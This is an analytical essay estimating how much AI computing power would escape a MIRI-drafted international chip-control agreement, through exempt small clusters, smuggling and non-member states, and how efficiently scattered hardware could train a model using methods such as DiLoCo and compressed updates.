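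In early 2025, Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's installed computing power was about 4 million H100-equivalents, with 77 percent of it in Hopper chips. The rest, including any Blackwell chips in the count, came to at most 0.9 million. A100s and earlier models are no longer made, so the Nvidia pre-Hopper chips that remain today, including those sold before 2022, also total at most 0.9 million H100-equivalents.

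The stock of older accelerators will soon be much larger because it will include Nvidia's Hopper chips. Epoch AI found that a generation of Nvidia chips tends to fall below half of the company's cumulative computing power about four years after its introduction. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a similar figure for frontier training, with a median of 3.9 years from a leading chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it. Nvidia first shipped the H100 in the autumn of 2022, so Hopper chips are reaching that age now. Measured in H100-equivalents, there is about fourteen times as much Hopper computing power as there is from the A100s in the table.

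### Age exempts nothing

MIRI's draft has no exception for old hardware. An A100 counts toward the size limit in proportion to its speed, as about 0.32 of an H100. A data center with 10,000 A100s therefore holds about 3,200 H100-equivalents, two hundred times the limit, and its owner would have to register it.

An old chip joins the legal remainder only if it ends up in a small set. A company that replaces its accelerators may keep the old ones for lighter work, usually in the same covered facility, scrap them, or sell them to many small buyers. Sales before the agreement starts matter most, because inspectors would have no record of where those chips went. If large owners sold a tenth of the world's Hopper chips in small lots before then, the legal remainder would grow by nearly half a million H100-equivalents, more than all the A100s in the table.

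The draft's separate memory limit of 1,280 GB affects old chips most. Nvidia sold the A100 with either 40 or 80 GB. By speed alone, the draft would allow 50 A100s, since 50 × 0.315 is just under 16 H100-equivalents. But 16 of the 80 GB chips reach the memory limit, which reduces the largest permitted set to about 5 H100-equivalents.

| Chip | Memory (GB) | H100-equivalents each | Most allowed by speed | Most allowed by memory | H100-equivalents in the largest permitted set |
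|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 32 | 0.13 | 126 | 40 | 5 |
| A100 (2020) | 40 | 0.32 | 50 | 32 | 10 |
| A100 (2020) | 80 | 0.32 | 50 | 16 | 5 |
| H100 (2022) | 80 | 1 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| H20 (2024) | 96 | 0.15 | 107 | 13 | 2 |
| H200 (2024) | 141 | 1 | 16 | 9 | 9 |
| B200 (2024) | 192 | 2.5 | 6 | 6 | 15 |

The H20 shows the effect most clearly. Nvidia reduced the chip's speed to satisfy American export rules but gave it plenty of memory, so the memory limit cuts the permitted number of H20s from 107 to 13.

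At 40 percent of their rated speed, sixteen A100s would need about 16 years to reach the training limit of 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's more optimistic training times depend on an 8-bit floating-point mode that the A100 lacks. However, the memory limit does not stop many people from each owning a permitted set.

### What ownership says about small clusters

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. These companies run very large data centers, so nearly all of their chips would fall under the agreement.

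The other 29 percent came to about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If the share has held, the total is now about 12 million. This is a very loose upper limit on what small owners hold, because it includes xAI, whose Colossus data center alone had 200,000 chips in early 2025, and the many cloud companies that rent out chips by the thousand. It also includes nearly all of China's AI chips, about a tenth of the world's computing power by Epoch AI's count. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the remaining owners, but most of their chips are from Nvidia.

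The way manufacturers package chips gives a much tighter ceiling. Data-center chips mostly come in servers, typically with eight chips each, and recent servers are too powerful to be exempt. A standard server with eight B200s totals about 18 H100-equivalents, which exceeds the size limit. Most Blackwell chips come in an even larger unit, a cabinet of 72 chips that totals about 180 H100-equivalents, more than eleven times the limit. A server with eight of AMD's MI300X chips is within the speed limit, but its 1,536 GB of memory exceeds the memory limit. Google and Amazon have kept nearly all of the chips they design in their own data centers.

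Of the chips in the sales table, that leaves the A100 and the Hopper generation as the main candidates for small clusters. Two servers of H100s or 80 GB A100s fit within both limits, as does one server of H200s. Together, these generations total 4.9 million H100-equivalents. The five big companies bought around half of Nvidia's flagship chips from 2023 to 2025, which leaves about 2.5 million for everyone else. Chips from before 2022 might raise this to about 3 million.

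Much of the 3 million is surely in large clusters too, so the number in small clusters must be well below 3 million. But the count omits the L40, which people can buy as a single card, and some Blackwell chips also come in units smaller than a full server. There is no sign in Nvidia's revenue that these are a large category. One analyst forecast L40 sales of $2 billion to $3 billion for 2023, when Nvidia's revenue from AI computing hardware was almost $40 billion.

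### From cluster sizes to a share

Estimating the share from below requires a distribution of cluster sizes. MIRI uses a Pareto curve, a standard description of quantities such as wealth and city populations, where a few values are very large and most are small. The number of clusters above a given size is inversely proportional to that size raised to the power *a*. If *a* is 1, there are a tenth as many clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents as above 100. If *a* is 0.5, there are about a third as many, and the largest clusters hold nearly all the computing power.

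The share of computing power in small clusters follows from the exponent and three sizes: the smallest cluster *m*, the largest cluster *M* and the size limit *L*.

1. For a Pareto curve, the number of clusters near size *x* is proportional to x^(−a−1).
2. Each of them contributes computing power *x*, so together they contribute in proportion to x × x^(−a−1), or x^(−a).
3. Adding up these contributions from the smallest cluster to some size *s* gives (s^(1−a) − m^(1−a)) / (1−a).
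4. Dividing the sum up to *L* by the sum up to *M* gives the share below the size limit:

S = (L^(1−a) − m^(1−a)) / (M^(1−a) − m^(1−a))

When *a* is exactly 1, the third step gives a logarithm instead, and the share is S = ln(L/m) / ln(M/m).

Suppose clusters range from 1 to 300,000 H100-equivalents. The upper figure matches the largest data center in mid-2025, according to Epoch AI. With an exponent of 0.5, the powers in the formula are square roots, so clusters below 16 H100-equivalents hold (4 − 1) / (548 − 1), or 0.5 percent, of the computing power. With an exponent of 1, every tenfold range of sizes holds the same amount of computing power. The whole range spans about 5.5 factors of ten and the part below 16 spans 1.2, so small clusters hold 22 percent.

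| Exponent | Share below 16 | Millions of H100-equivalents, from a stock of 40 million | Number of clusters below 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.2 | 55,000 |
| 0.8 | 6.5% | 2.6 | 780,000 |
| 1 | 22% | 8.8 | 3 million |

These exponents are illustrative, and the results they give differ by a factor of about forty. The other inputs matter much less. Epoch AI estimates that the data center Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle has roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents. Using that as the largest cluster size lowers the middle result from 6.5 to 5.4 percent. Reducing the smallest cluster size to a single A100 raises it to about 8 percent.

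The last row cannot be right because it puts 8.8 million H100-equivalents in small clusters, while the chips sold in small enough units and to eligible buyers total only about 3 million. It would also require an implausible 3 million separate owners or sites, each with about three H100-equivalents of data-center chips. The middle row, with 2.6 million, is close to that maximum and would be true only if nearly every eligible chip outside the five big companies were in a small cluster.

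### Why data on large clusters cannot settle the exponent

The best public data on cluster sizes come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), for which Pilz, Sanders and colleagues collected details of 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025. They searched company announcements, existing lists of supercomputers and records of notable AI models, then looked up the number and type of chips in each system. MIRI fits its Pareto curve to this dataset.

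None of those 500 systems is small enough to be exempt. Pilz and colleagues included a system only if, when it began operating, it had at least 1 percent of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer. In early 2019 the leader was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, whose 27,648 V100s equal about 3,500 H100s, so the threshold was about 35 H100-equivalents, twice the size limit. By March 2025 the leader was Colossus, and the threshold had risen to about 2,000. A curve fitted to recent systems must therefore be extended downward by a factor of more than a hundred to reach the size limit, and 2,000 to reach a single H100.

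The dataset is also incomplete. Pilz and colleagues estimate that it captures 10 to 20 percent of the capacity of all systems that meet their definition, and coverage is about half for the systems behind the 25 largest training runs. Large systems are announced in press releases more often than small ones. If the missing systems are mostly near the threshold, a curve fitted to the rest will have too low an exponent and will understate the share of small clusters. The moving threshold also distorts the fit. Performance of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year, so a list that pools six years of systems mixes clusters that were large for 2019 with ones that would have been unremarkable in 2025.

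Even with perfect data on large clusters, we would not know whether the same curve applies to small ones. Companies build giant clusters to train or serve AI models and choose the size based on their budgets and the available electricity, while a university department buys one or two servers because that is what a grant will pay for. Servers hold eight chips, so small cluster sizes come in jumps, with many at 8 and 16 chips and few in between. A smooth curve could fit the large systems very well and still be several times too high or too low for small ones.

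If the world's stock is 40 million H100-equivalents and the largest site has 700,000, a Pareto curve with an exponent of 0.9 puts 28 percent of the computing power in the 60 largest sites. That is almost exactly the share reported for the list of very large sites that Liang describes. The same curve puts 11 percent, or 4.5 million H100-equivalents, in clusters below the size limit. The chips sold in suitable units could not provide that much, so the curve overestimates the computing power in small clusters even though it fits the largest sites.

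The result is also very sensitive to the share held by the top 60 sites. If Epoch AI's list has missed some large sites and the top 60 hold 35 percent, the exponent drops to 0.8 and the small clusters' share falls by half, to 5.4 percent. Nobody knows the top 60's share accurately enough to rule out either value.

A survey of small owners would help much more than more data on giant data centers. Researchers could ask a random sample of universities and companies how many accelerators they have, or trace where server makers such as Dell and Supermicro shipped their eight-chip Hopper machines.

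### A working range

The lower end of the range, 0.2 million H100-equivalents, comes from the exponent of 0.5. It implies 55,000 small clusters, which seems low for all the world's universities, hospitals, research institutes and technology firms but is not absurd. The upper end is the ceiling of 3 million derived from ownership and packaging. The geometric mean of the two is about 0.8 million. Rounding this up to 1 million partly allows for the L40s and other cards that Epoch AI does not count.

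One million H100-equivalents is 2.5 percent of the world's AI chips and adds about 10^21 FLOP/s to R in the formula for training time. This hardware would reach the training limit in about 17 minutes if it ran at full speed as a single machine. Its owners have far fewer machines to connect than owners of gaming cards, and each chip has much more memory, so p and e could be higher than one would expect from its size.

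The computing power in exempt clusters should grow slowly even if the world's stock keeps doubling, because most new chips come in servers that exceed the limit. The main exception would be a wave of used Hopper servers. If the agreement's technical body later lowered the size limit to 8 H100-equivalents, an owner with two H100 servers would have to register. With an exponent of 0.8, the lower limit would reduce the computing power in exempt clusters by about 30 percent, from 2.6 million to 1.8 million H100-equivalents.

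## Chips that are unregistered, smuggled or in states outside the agreement

Owners could legally keep about 11 million H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, nearly all in gaming cards. The actual total outside would be larger, because authorities would need time to register the clusters above the size limit, would never find some of them, and would have no power over chips in states that stay out. Two years into the agreement, missed chips in member states might add about 1 million H100-equivalents (range 0.3 million to 3 million). States that refuse to join could add anything from almost nothing to 7 million. Many of these chips would already be in working data centers, so they could contribute far more to a training run than the same computing power in gaming cards.

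### The registration timetable

In an appendix to their draft, Scher and colleagues would have authorities register the largest clusters first, because these could reach the training limit soonest. Clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents would be registered on day 1, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and all others above the size limit of 16 by year 2. Scher and colleagues expect governments to be monitoring domestic clusters above 1,000 before the agreement takes effect, which would make the day 1 deadline less abrupt.

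Article V of the same draft gives each state 120 days to locate, inventory and consolidate every covered cluster, while the appendix allows two years for the smallest ones. The appendix expects owners to have reported all covered clusters by day 100, which would leave the rest of the two years for finding unreported ones. But Article V makes the state responsible for locating those too, so a state that followed the appendix could be in breach for more than a year and a half.

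The Pareto curve for cluster sizes gives a rough estimate of how much computing power would remain outside the agreement at each stage. The table assumes a world stock of 40 million H100-equivalents, in clusters of 1 to 300,000, and that authorities find every cluster on time. The two ends of each range come from Pareto exponents of 0.5 and 0.8.

| Deadline | Clusters registered | Clusters to find since the last deadline | Still outside (millions of H100-equivalents) |
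|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | above 10,000 | 500 to 600 | 7 to 12 |
| Day 10 | above 1,000 | 1,600 to 2,900 | 2 to 10 |
| Day 100 | above 100 | 5,000 to 18,000 | 0.7 to 5 |
| Year 2 | above 16 | 11,000 to 73,000 | 0.2 to 3 |

An exponent of 0.8 would put the first row above 18 million, but everyone except the five biggest companies owns only 12 million in total, so the table uses 12 million. The high figure for day 10 is probably also too high, because it would leave very little for those other owners' large data centers. Everything in the last row is legal.

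On day 1, inspectors would need to reach 500 to 600 sites to cover at least 70 percent of the world's AI computing power. In the last stage, they would be looking for tens of thousands of clusters that together hold between 1 and 7 percent of it.

The deadlines closely match the draft's optimistic training times, by which 10,000 H100s would reach the training limit in 1.2 days and 1,000 would reach it in 11.7 days. A cluster just above a registration line would come under monitoring shortly before it could finish a forbidden run started when the agreement began, but one just below a line would have much more time than it needed. A cluster of 9,000 H100-equivalents could finish in 1.3 days but has until day 10 to register, and one of 900 could finish in 13 days but has until day 100. Article V's single deadline would work much better for small clusters, if authorities could meet it. Only clusters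 above about 97 H100-equivalents could reach the training limit in 120 days, while any covered cluster could reach it in two years.

### How many chips smugglers have brought into China

No government has ever tried to register all its AI chips, so nobody knows how many such an effort would miss. The closest evidence comes from several analysts' estimates of how many advanced AI chips have been smuggled into China since the United States restricted their export in October 2022.

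Scher and colleagues put the number at 100,000 to 1 million H100s, without explaining how they reached it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, estimated about 140,000 chips for 2024, with a 90 percent range of 20,000 to 800,000, by multiplying the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sold. CNAS (2025) also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Where sellers mentioned their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for single-card listings, which implies a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS considers these data patchy and probably unreliable. The analyst Aqib Zakaria projected the CNAS figure into 2025 for the newsletter ChinaTalk. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* stresses that such estimates vary widely.

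The most detailed estimate is in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which averages two calculations. One starts with indictments and news reports from 2024 and 2025, which describe about 282,000 H100-equivalents that allegedly left legal sales channels. Epoch AI lowers this total to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raises it to account for undetected cases. It assumes that about a quarter of all smuggling has been detected, but considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. The result is 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

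The other calculation starts with 38 to 150 sellers in the Chinese market in 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Epoch AI adds roughly a fifth for chips that buyers imported without a dealer and gets 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. This is largely the CNAS method with newer inputs, so the two organisations' similar estimates are weaker evidence than they would be if the methods were independent.

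| Estimate | Period | Central figure (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | up to 2025 | none given | 100,000 to 1 million |
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Customs records offer a partial check. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At $15,000 to $25,000 per H100-equivalent, the price in most of the large cases on Epoch AI's list, the $3.2 billion gap would correspond to 130,000 to 210,000 H100-equivalents passing through Malaysia. Trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, so the gap does not prove smuggling.

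Prosecutions give firmer numbers for single cases, but two cases make up nine tenths of the total on Epoch AI's list. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents. The other involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and 111,000 H100-equivalents. Most cases are far smaller, such as one in Florida that involved 400 A100s, equal to about 126 H100s (Fortune, 2026).

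The Megaspeed figure is in dispute. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, recounts that Nvidia's audit found only about 86,000 of the 136,000 or more chips Megaspeed had imported. Nvidia later said it had identified substantially all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. Without Megaspeed, the cases on Epoch AI's list total only about 170,000 H100-equivalents. But Grunewald also cites a news report that Chinese companies moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. At the prices above, that would be 300,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents, more than all the cases on the list combined. The news report relies on two unnamed people, and some of these chips may be among those Megaspeed bought.

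Seizures and individual shipping records account for almost none of the smuggled computing power. The shipment in Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) contained fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, traced 50 shipments worth $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025, and another 56 chips that Chinese universities and research institutes bought. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the real volume.

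The undetected share therefore matters more than any other input. In an interview in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology points out that a lot depends on whether 50 or 90 percent of smuggling is hidden. If the 282,000 H100-equivalents in the known cases are all real, the total is about 560,000 if 50 percent is hidden and about 2.8 million if 90 percent is.

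### From smuggled chips to unregistered ones

Smuggled chips would not necessarily stay unregistered, because China would be a founding member of the coalition and a huge data center is equally visible whether or not its owner bought the chips legally. The smuggling estimates are more useful as a measure of how many chips are missing from the sales records that authorities would use to check owners' declarations. The world's stock of 40 million H100-equivalents already includes these chips.

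Epoch AI's central estimate was about 3 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. If the same share of today's stock is missing from the records, that is 1.2 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 0.5 million to 3 million when Epoch AI's range is scaled the same way. Authorities would find some of these chips in large data centers, but they would miss some legally bought chips whose owners never reported them. A working figure of 1 million for member states seems fair, with the lower end of the range reduced to 0.3 million in case the search goes well.

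### States that do not join

About 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The other 18 percent, about 7 million H100-equivalents, would all be outside the agreement if only the two founding members took part. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects broad membership, since most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both. If the states that stayed out had a tenth of the 7 million, they would add 0.7 million H100-equivalents to the computing power outside the agreement.

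Even a small holdout could be dangerous, because its chips could all be in one data center and no local law would forbid the training run. A single site with 10,000 H100s, less than a five-hundredth of the 7 million, could reach the training limit in just over a day.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a coalition could contain states outside it because it would control the supply of chips. Its members would include the home countries of the chip designers, TSMC, ASML and the three companies that dominate the market for high-bandwidth memory (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron). States outside the coalition could not buy new AI chips or rent the coalition's, and the chips they already had would gradually wear out. If one still tried to build superintelligence, the coalition would respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or force.

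Huawei's difficulties support the claim about supply. Epoch AI estimates that the company, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1 percent by 2028 without foreign memory. A smaller country would presumably do much worse. But even 4 percent of Nvidia's output would have been roughly half a million H100-equivalents in the first nine months of 2026. Limiting the supply of chips therefore works far better if China is a member, as the draft assumes.

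The main objection is that better algorithms could make up for a lack of chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability has fallen threefold each year. If a sixth of a holdout's chips failed every year, an annual improvement of only 20 percent would cancel the loss. The MIRI Technical Governance Team accepts that algorithmic progress in these states could eventually nullify the coalition's advantage, but thinks this would take a state with few chips many years. The draft would forbid people and companies from member states to help with this research. How long containment lasts depends on how much algorithmic progress requires large experiments and a large community of researchers. Without them, progress might fall far below the historical rate, but the holdout's position would weaken only if progress nearly stopped.

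### Whether the old stock matters

Some critics doubt that governments need to search for existing chips, since new production will soon far exceed them. Total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Even at Epoch AI's latest rate of 2.6-fold, today's 40 million H100-equivalents will be 38 percent of the world's stock in a year, 15 percent in two years and 6 percent in three. By then, a government that had tracked only new chips from the factory would be monitoring 94 percent of the total.

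Scher and colleagues reply that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. The last 6 percent would still be 40 million H100-equivalents, minus any that had broken, and they could train the same models as before. One percent of them in a single data center could repeat Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B in about three days. Scher and colleagues also think voluntary registration would not be enough, because some owners would refuse and the United States and China would each suspect the other of hiding chips.

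The objection also assumes that production keeps growing, which the agreement might prevent. The draft lets the coalition's Executive Council limit yearly production to what is needed to replace old chips and expand modestly. Under such a limit, today's chips would remain a large part of the total as long as they worked.

The share of computing power that is hidden matters to a government mainly worried about its rivals, because a rival with a hidden 6 percent would have little advantage over a country with most of the rest. It matters much less if, as MIRI fears, a single uncontrollable model could kill everyone.

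## What scattered hardware loses when it trains one model

Chips scattered across many sites do less useful training than the same chips in one data center. They spend time waiting for slow connections, and the methods that shorten the wait tend to make the model slightly worse. Distributed efficiency, the factor e in the formula for training time, covers both losses. It is probably about 0.5 for a few dozen well-equipped sites. For 10,000 participants, the best available guess is 0.1 to 0.15, but nobody has trained a large model with close to that many. Most gaming cards also have too little memory to train even a small language model on their own.

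### Why ordinary training needs fast links

In the usual method, data parallelism, many machines each hold a copy of the model (a replica) and process different pieces of text. Each machine computes a gradient, a list of small corrections with one number for every parameter. The machines then exchange and average their gradients, and all apply the same correction. No machine can start the next batch of text until the exchange ends, so one slow connection delays every chip in the run.

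Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives a worked example of training DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, over home internet connections. These connections typically upload about 60 megabits per second (Mbps).

1. Its developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in batches of 63 million, which makes about 235,000 updates.
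2. For each update, a participant sends and receives 671 billion numbers of 32 bits each. That is 43 trillion bits, or about 8 days of traffic at 60 Mbps.
3. At 8 days each, 235,000 updates take about 5,000 years.

By the same arithmetic, the largest model that could synchronize within ten minutes has about 600 million parameters.

Data centers avoid the problem with very fast links. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, put their speed at tens of gigabytes per second between servers and hundreds within a server, thousands of times faster than a home connection. Messages in a data center also arrive within microseconds, whereas a round trip over the internet takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds.

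Ordinary training also works badly when machines drop out. Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and each time the operators restarted from a saved copy. In a network of private computers, someone may leave every few minutes, and a run that restarted each time would make little progress.

### Fewer synchronizations

Machines don't have to synchronize after every batch. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo (short for Distributed Low-Communication), which works in rounds:

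1. Every replica starts from the same parameters.
2. Each replica trains alone on its own share of the data for a set number of steps, often between 30 and 500.
3. Each replica subtracts its new parameters from the old ones, and the network averages these differences.
4. The network treats the average as one large correction and applies it to the old parameters, with some momentum from earlier rounds.
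5. Every replica receives the result and starts again.

With 500 local steps per round, traffic falls 500-fold, and the 5,000 years in Epoch AI's example shrink to about ten. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the model in parts while training continues, so the chips spend less time idle.

Replicas drift apart between synchronizations, so their average is usually a little worse than one model trained on all the data together. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, varied the number of local steps from 1 to 300. A single step gave the worst model, but beyond that, more steps gave slightly worse models, though the effect was weaker for larger models.

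Even so, a very large model needs a better connection than most homes have. In simulations by Charles and colleagues, replicas of a 671-billion-parameter model that synchronized every 300 steps needed 1.7 gigabits per second to spend half their time computing. Ordinary training needed 324 gigabits per second. The simulations assumed very fast replicas that complete a step every 20 seconds. A slower replica sends less data per hour, so it can use a slower link, but it also contributes less to the training.

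### Smaller updates

Participants can also compress what they send by rounding each number to fewer bits (quantization) or by sending only some of the numbers, usually the largest (sparsification). Both methods make the update less accurate. To limit the error, a participant can store whatever it left out and add it to a later update.

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used all of these techniques to train a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet. Each participant sent only 64 of every 4,096 numbers in its update, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This averages 0.22 bits per parameter instead of 32, a 146-fold reduction. Participants also took 30 local steps per round, so overall they sent about 4,400 times less data than in ordinary training. The same reduction would bring Epoch AI's 5,000 years down to roughly 15 months.

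Such heavy compression seems to reduce quality only slightly, but there is little evidence at large scale. Its developers report that the method beats plain DiLoCo in direct comparisons, but those used much smaller models. In the 72-billion-parameter run, progress stalled late in training until the team reduced the size of each combined correction. Developers have also tried updates of one bit per parameter, but Epoch AI notes that nobody has shown these to work at scale.

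Lidin and colleagues report that each round had 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of communication, so the chips spent 94.5 percent of their time computing. They also assume that no participant exceeded 110 Mbps for uploads or 500 Mbps for downloads, which is hard to reconcile with 70 seconds of communication. At the stated compression, one update for a 72-billion-parameter model is about 2 GB, which takes 143 seconds to upload at 110 Mbps. Each participant also downloads up to 19 other updates, which takes ten minutes at 500 Mbps. At those speeds, the chips would have spent at most two thirds of their time computing, so the real connections were probably faster than the stated limits.

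Each participant's download in this scheme also grows with the number of participants. With 10,000 participants, each would have to download about 20 TB per round, which would take more than three days at 500 Mbps. A network of that size would need a different way to combine updates.

### Memory separates gaming cards from data-center chips

DiLoCo and compressed updates require every participant to hold a complete copy of the model. Training that copy takes much more memory than running the finished model. Each parameter usually takes 16 bytes, according to *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (2026) by Rafal Wojdyla of the research group Open Athena. Those bytes hold the parameter itself in two precisions, its gradient and the records that the training algorithm keeps about it. Intermediate results take up additional memory.

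| Hardware | Memory | Largest model it could train whole | Number needed to hold a 72-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5070 | 12 GB | 0.75 billion parameters | 96 |
| RTX 4090 | 24 GB | 1.5 billion | 48 |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 2 billion | 36 |
| H100 | 80 GB | 5 billion | 15 |
| Exempt cluster at the memory limit | 1,280 GB | 80 billion | 1 |

These are upper limits, because they leave no memory for intermediate results. So a single gaming card cannot hold a replica of any model worth worrying about. Even the few cards with 24 GB or more can hold at most 1.5 to 2 billion parameters. To spend 10^24 FLOP on a 2-billion-parameter model, a developer would need about 80 trillion tokens of text, more than five times what DeepSeek used to train a model over 300 times larger.

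Data-center chips in small clusters are much better suited to training one model. Developers often train on about 20 tokens per parameter, and training takes about six operations per parameter per token. At these ratios, the training limit of 10^24 FLOP allows a model of about 90 billion parameters. Training it requires about 1,500 GB of memory, slightly more than an exempt cluster can have under the memory limit MIRI added.

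The most advanced models have become harder to fit in memory. Many developers now use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a small part of the model. Wojdyla describes one such model with 535 billion parameters, about 23 billion of which are active for any token. It takes roughly as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary 23-billion-parameter model but more than twenty times the memory, about 8.6 TB. The need for so much memory favors large data centers over scattered hardware. Even on a very tightly connected Nvidia system, training reached only 21.5 percent of the chips' rated speed.

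### Splitting the model across machines

A model too large for one machine can be split across several. In pipeline parallelism, each machine stores a few consecutive layers of the model. It receives partly processed text from the previous machine, does its share of the calculation and sends the result to the next. Corrections later pass back through the machines in reverse order.

Machines in a pipeline must exchange data for every token, so they can't put off communicating until later. Suppose an RTX 4090 holds 1.5 billion parameters of a model as wide as Covenant-72B, which represents each token as 8,192 numbers when passing it between layers. At 40 percent of its rated speed, the card could process about 7,300 tokens per second. A 60 Mbps upload link could send only about 230 tokens per second, so the card would be idle 97 percent of the time.

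Slow connections waste less of the machines' time when the model is larger, because doubling a model's width doubles the data that passes between machines but quadruples the arithmetic in each layer. Researchers pointed this out in 2023 when they introduced SWARM, a pipeline method for unreliable machines with slow connections. SWARM also sends work around machines that have failed.

Protocol Models, a method from the internet-training company Pluralis Research, restricts the data that passes between layers to a much smaller set of possible values (a low-dimensional subspace), which makes the messages up to 100 times smaller. In the RTX 4090 example, this reduction would be enough to keep the card busy.

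Compressing the data passed between layers is riskier than compressing updates, because errors build up from one layer to the next. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (Ramasinghe, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2026) explains that standard methods often damage the model at high compression. Protocol Models avoid most of this damage by building the restriction into the model from the start, so the technique is hard to apply to an existing model.

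Ramasinghe and colleagues, also at Pluralis, use another approach for further training of existing models. Most machines drop a random 95 percent of the numbers they would normally pass on, while a small separate group occasionally does the full calculation and its results help correct the others. Over connections of about 200 Mbps, this matched the quality of uncompressed training and, together with compressed updates, ran more than 40 times faster. Slightly outdated corrections still help because further training changes an existing model only slowly. Based on their analysis, the researchers predict no benefit when training a model from scratch.

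Machines can also divide up a long text. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) describes training an 800-million-parameter model with each 132,000-token passage split across eight A100s. Without compression, training over 300 Mbps links was more than 20 times slower than over data-center links. With compression, the model matched the quality of the centrally trained one, but it was tiny by current standards.

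### From model quality to distributed efficiency

Charles and colleagues provide the best data for turning a loss of quality into a number for e. They trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters with one, two, four and eight replicas, and measured each model's loss, which is its average error in predicting text it has not seen. They summarized the results in a formula:

L = 19.226 × N^(−0.0985) × M^(0.0116)

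L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and M is the number of replicas. Loss is lower for larger models and rises slightly with more replicas. The extra computation needed to offset that rise can be calculated in three steps.

1. To keep L the same as M grows, N must grow in proportion to M^(0.0116/0.0985), or M^0.118.
2. Charles and colleagues train on 20 tokens per parameter, so the amount of text grows with the model and total computation grows with N².
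3. Computation therefore grows in proportion to M^0.236.

For eight replicas, this formula gives 1.6 times the computation of a single replica. Epoch AI derives 1.5 times from the same study and extrapolates to about six times for 10,000 replicas, where the formula gives nearly nine times. The gap comes entirely from the small difference at eight replicas, which grows with every further doubling.

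Distributed efficiency is the share of time that the chips spend computing, divided by this extra computation. Time spent waiting for the network lowers e but not u. The table assumes that chips compute 90 percent of the time. Lidin and colleagues report 94.5 percent for their own internet run and calculate 82 percent for an earlier one, INTELLECT-1.

| Replicas | Extra computation, Epoch AI | Extra computation, formula of Charles and colleagues | Distributed efficiency |
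|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.5 times | 1.6 times | 0.55 to 0.60 |
| 100 | 2.5 times | 3.0 times | 0.30 to 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 3.8 times | 5.1 times | 0.18 to 0.23 |
| 10,000 | 6.0 times | 8.8 times | 0.10 to 0.15 |

A replica can be one server or a chain of gaming cards that split one model among them, so a network of gaming cards has far fewer replicas than cards.

### How far the sixfold figure goes beyond the data

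Only the first row of this table is based on measurements. Going from one replica to eight takes three doublings, and going from eight to 10,000 takes more than ten more. Charles and colleagues tested eight replicas only on models with up to 2.4 billion parameters, and tested no more than four at 10 billion parameters.

The choice of formula matters a great deal when extrapolating this far. Charles and colleagues tested how well four formulas predicted held-out results, and the simple one above did worst. The best one puts the number of replicas directly into an exponent, so it gives no sensible answer for 10,000 replicas.

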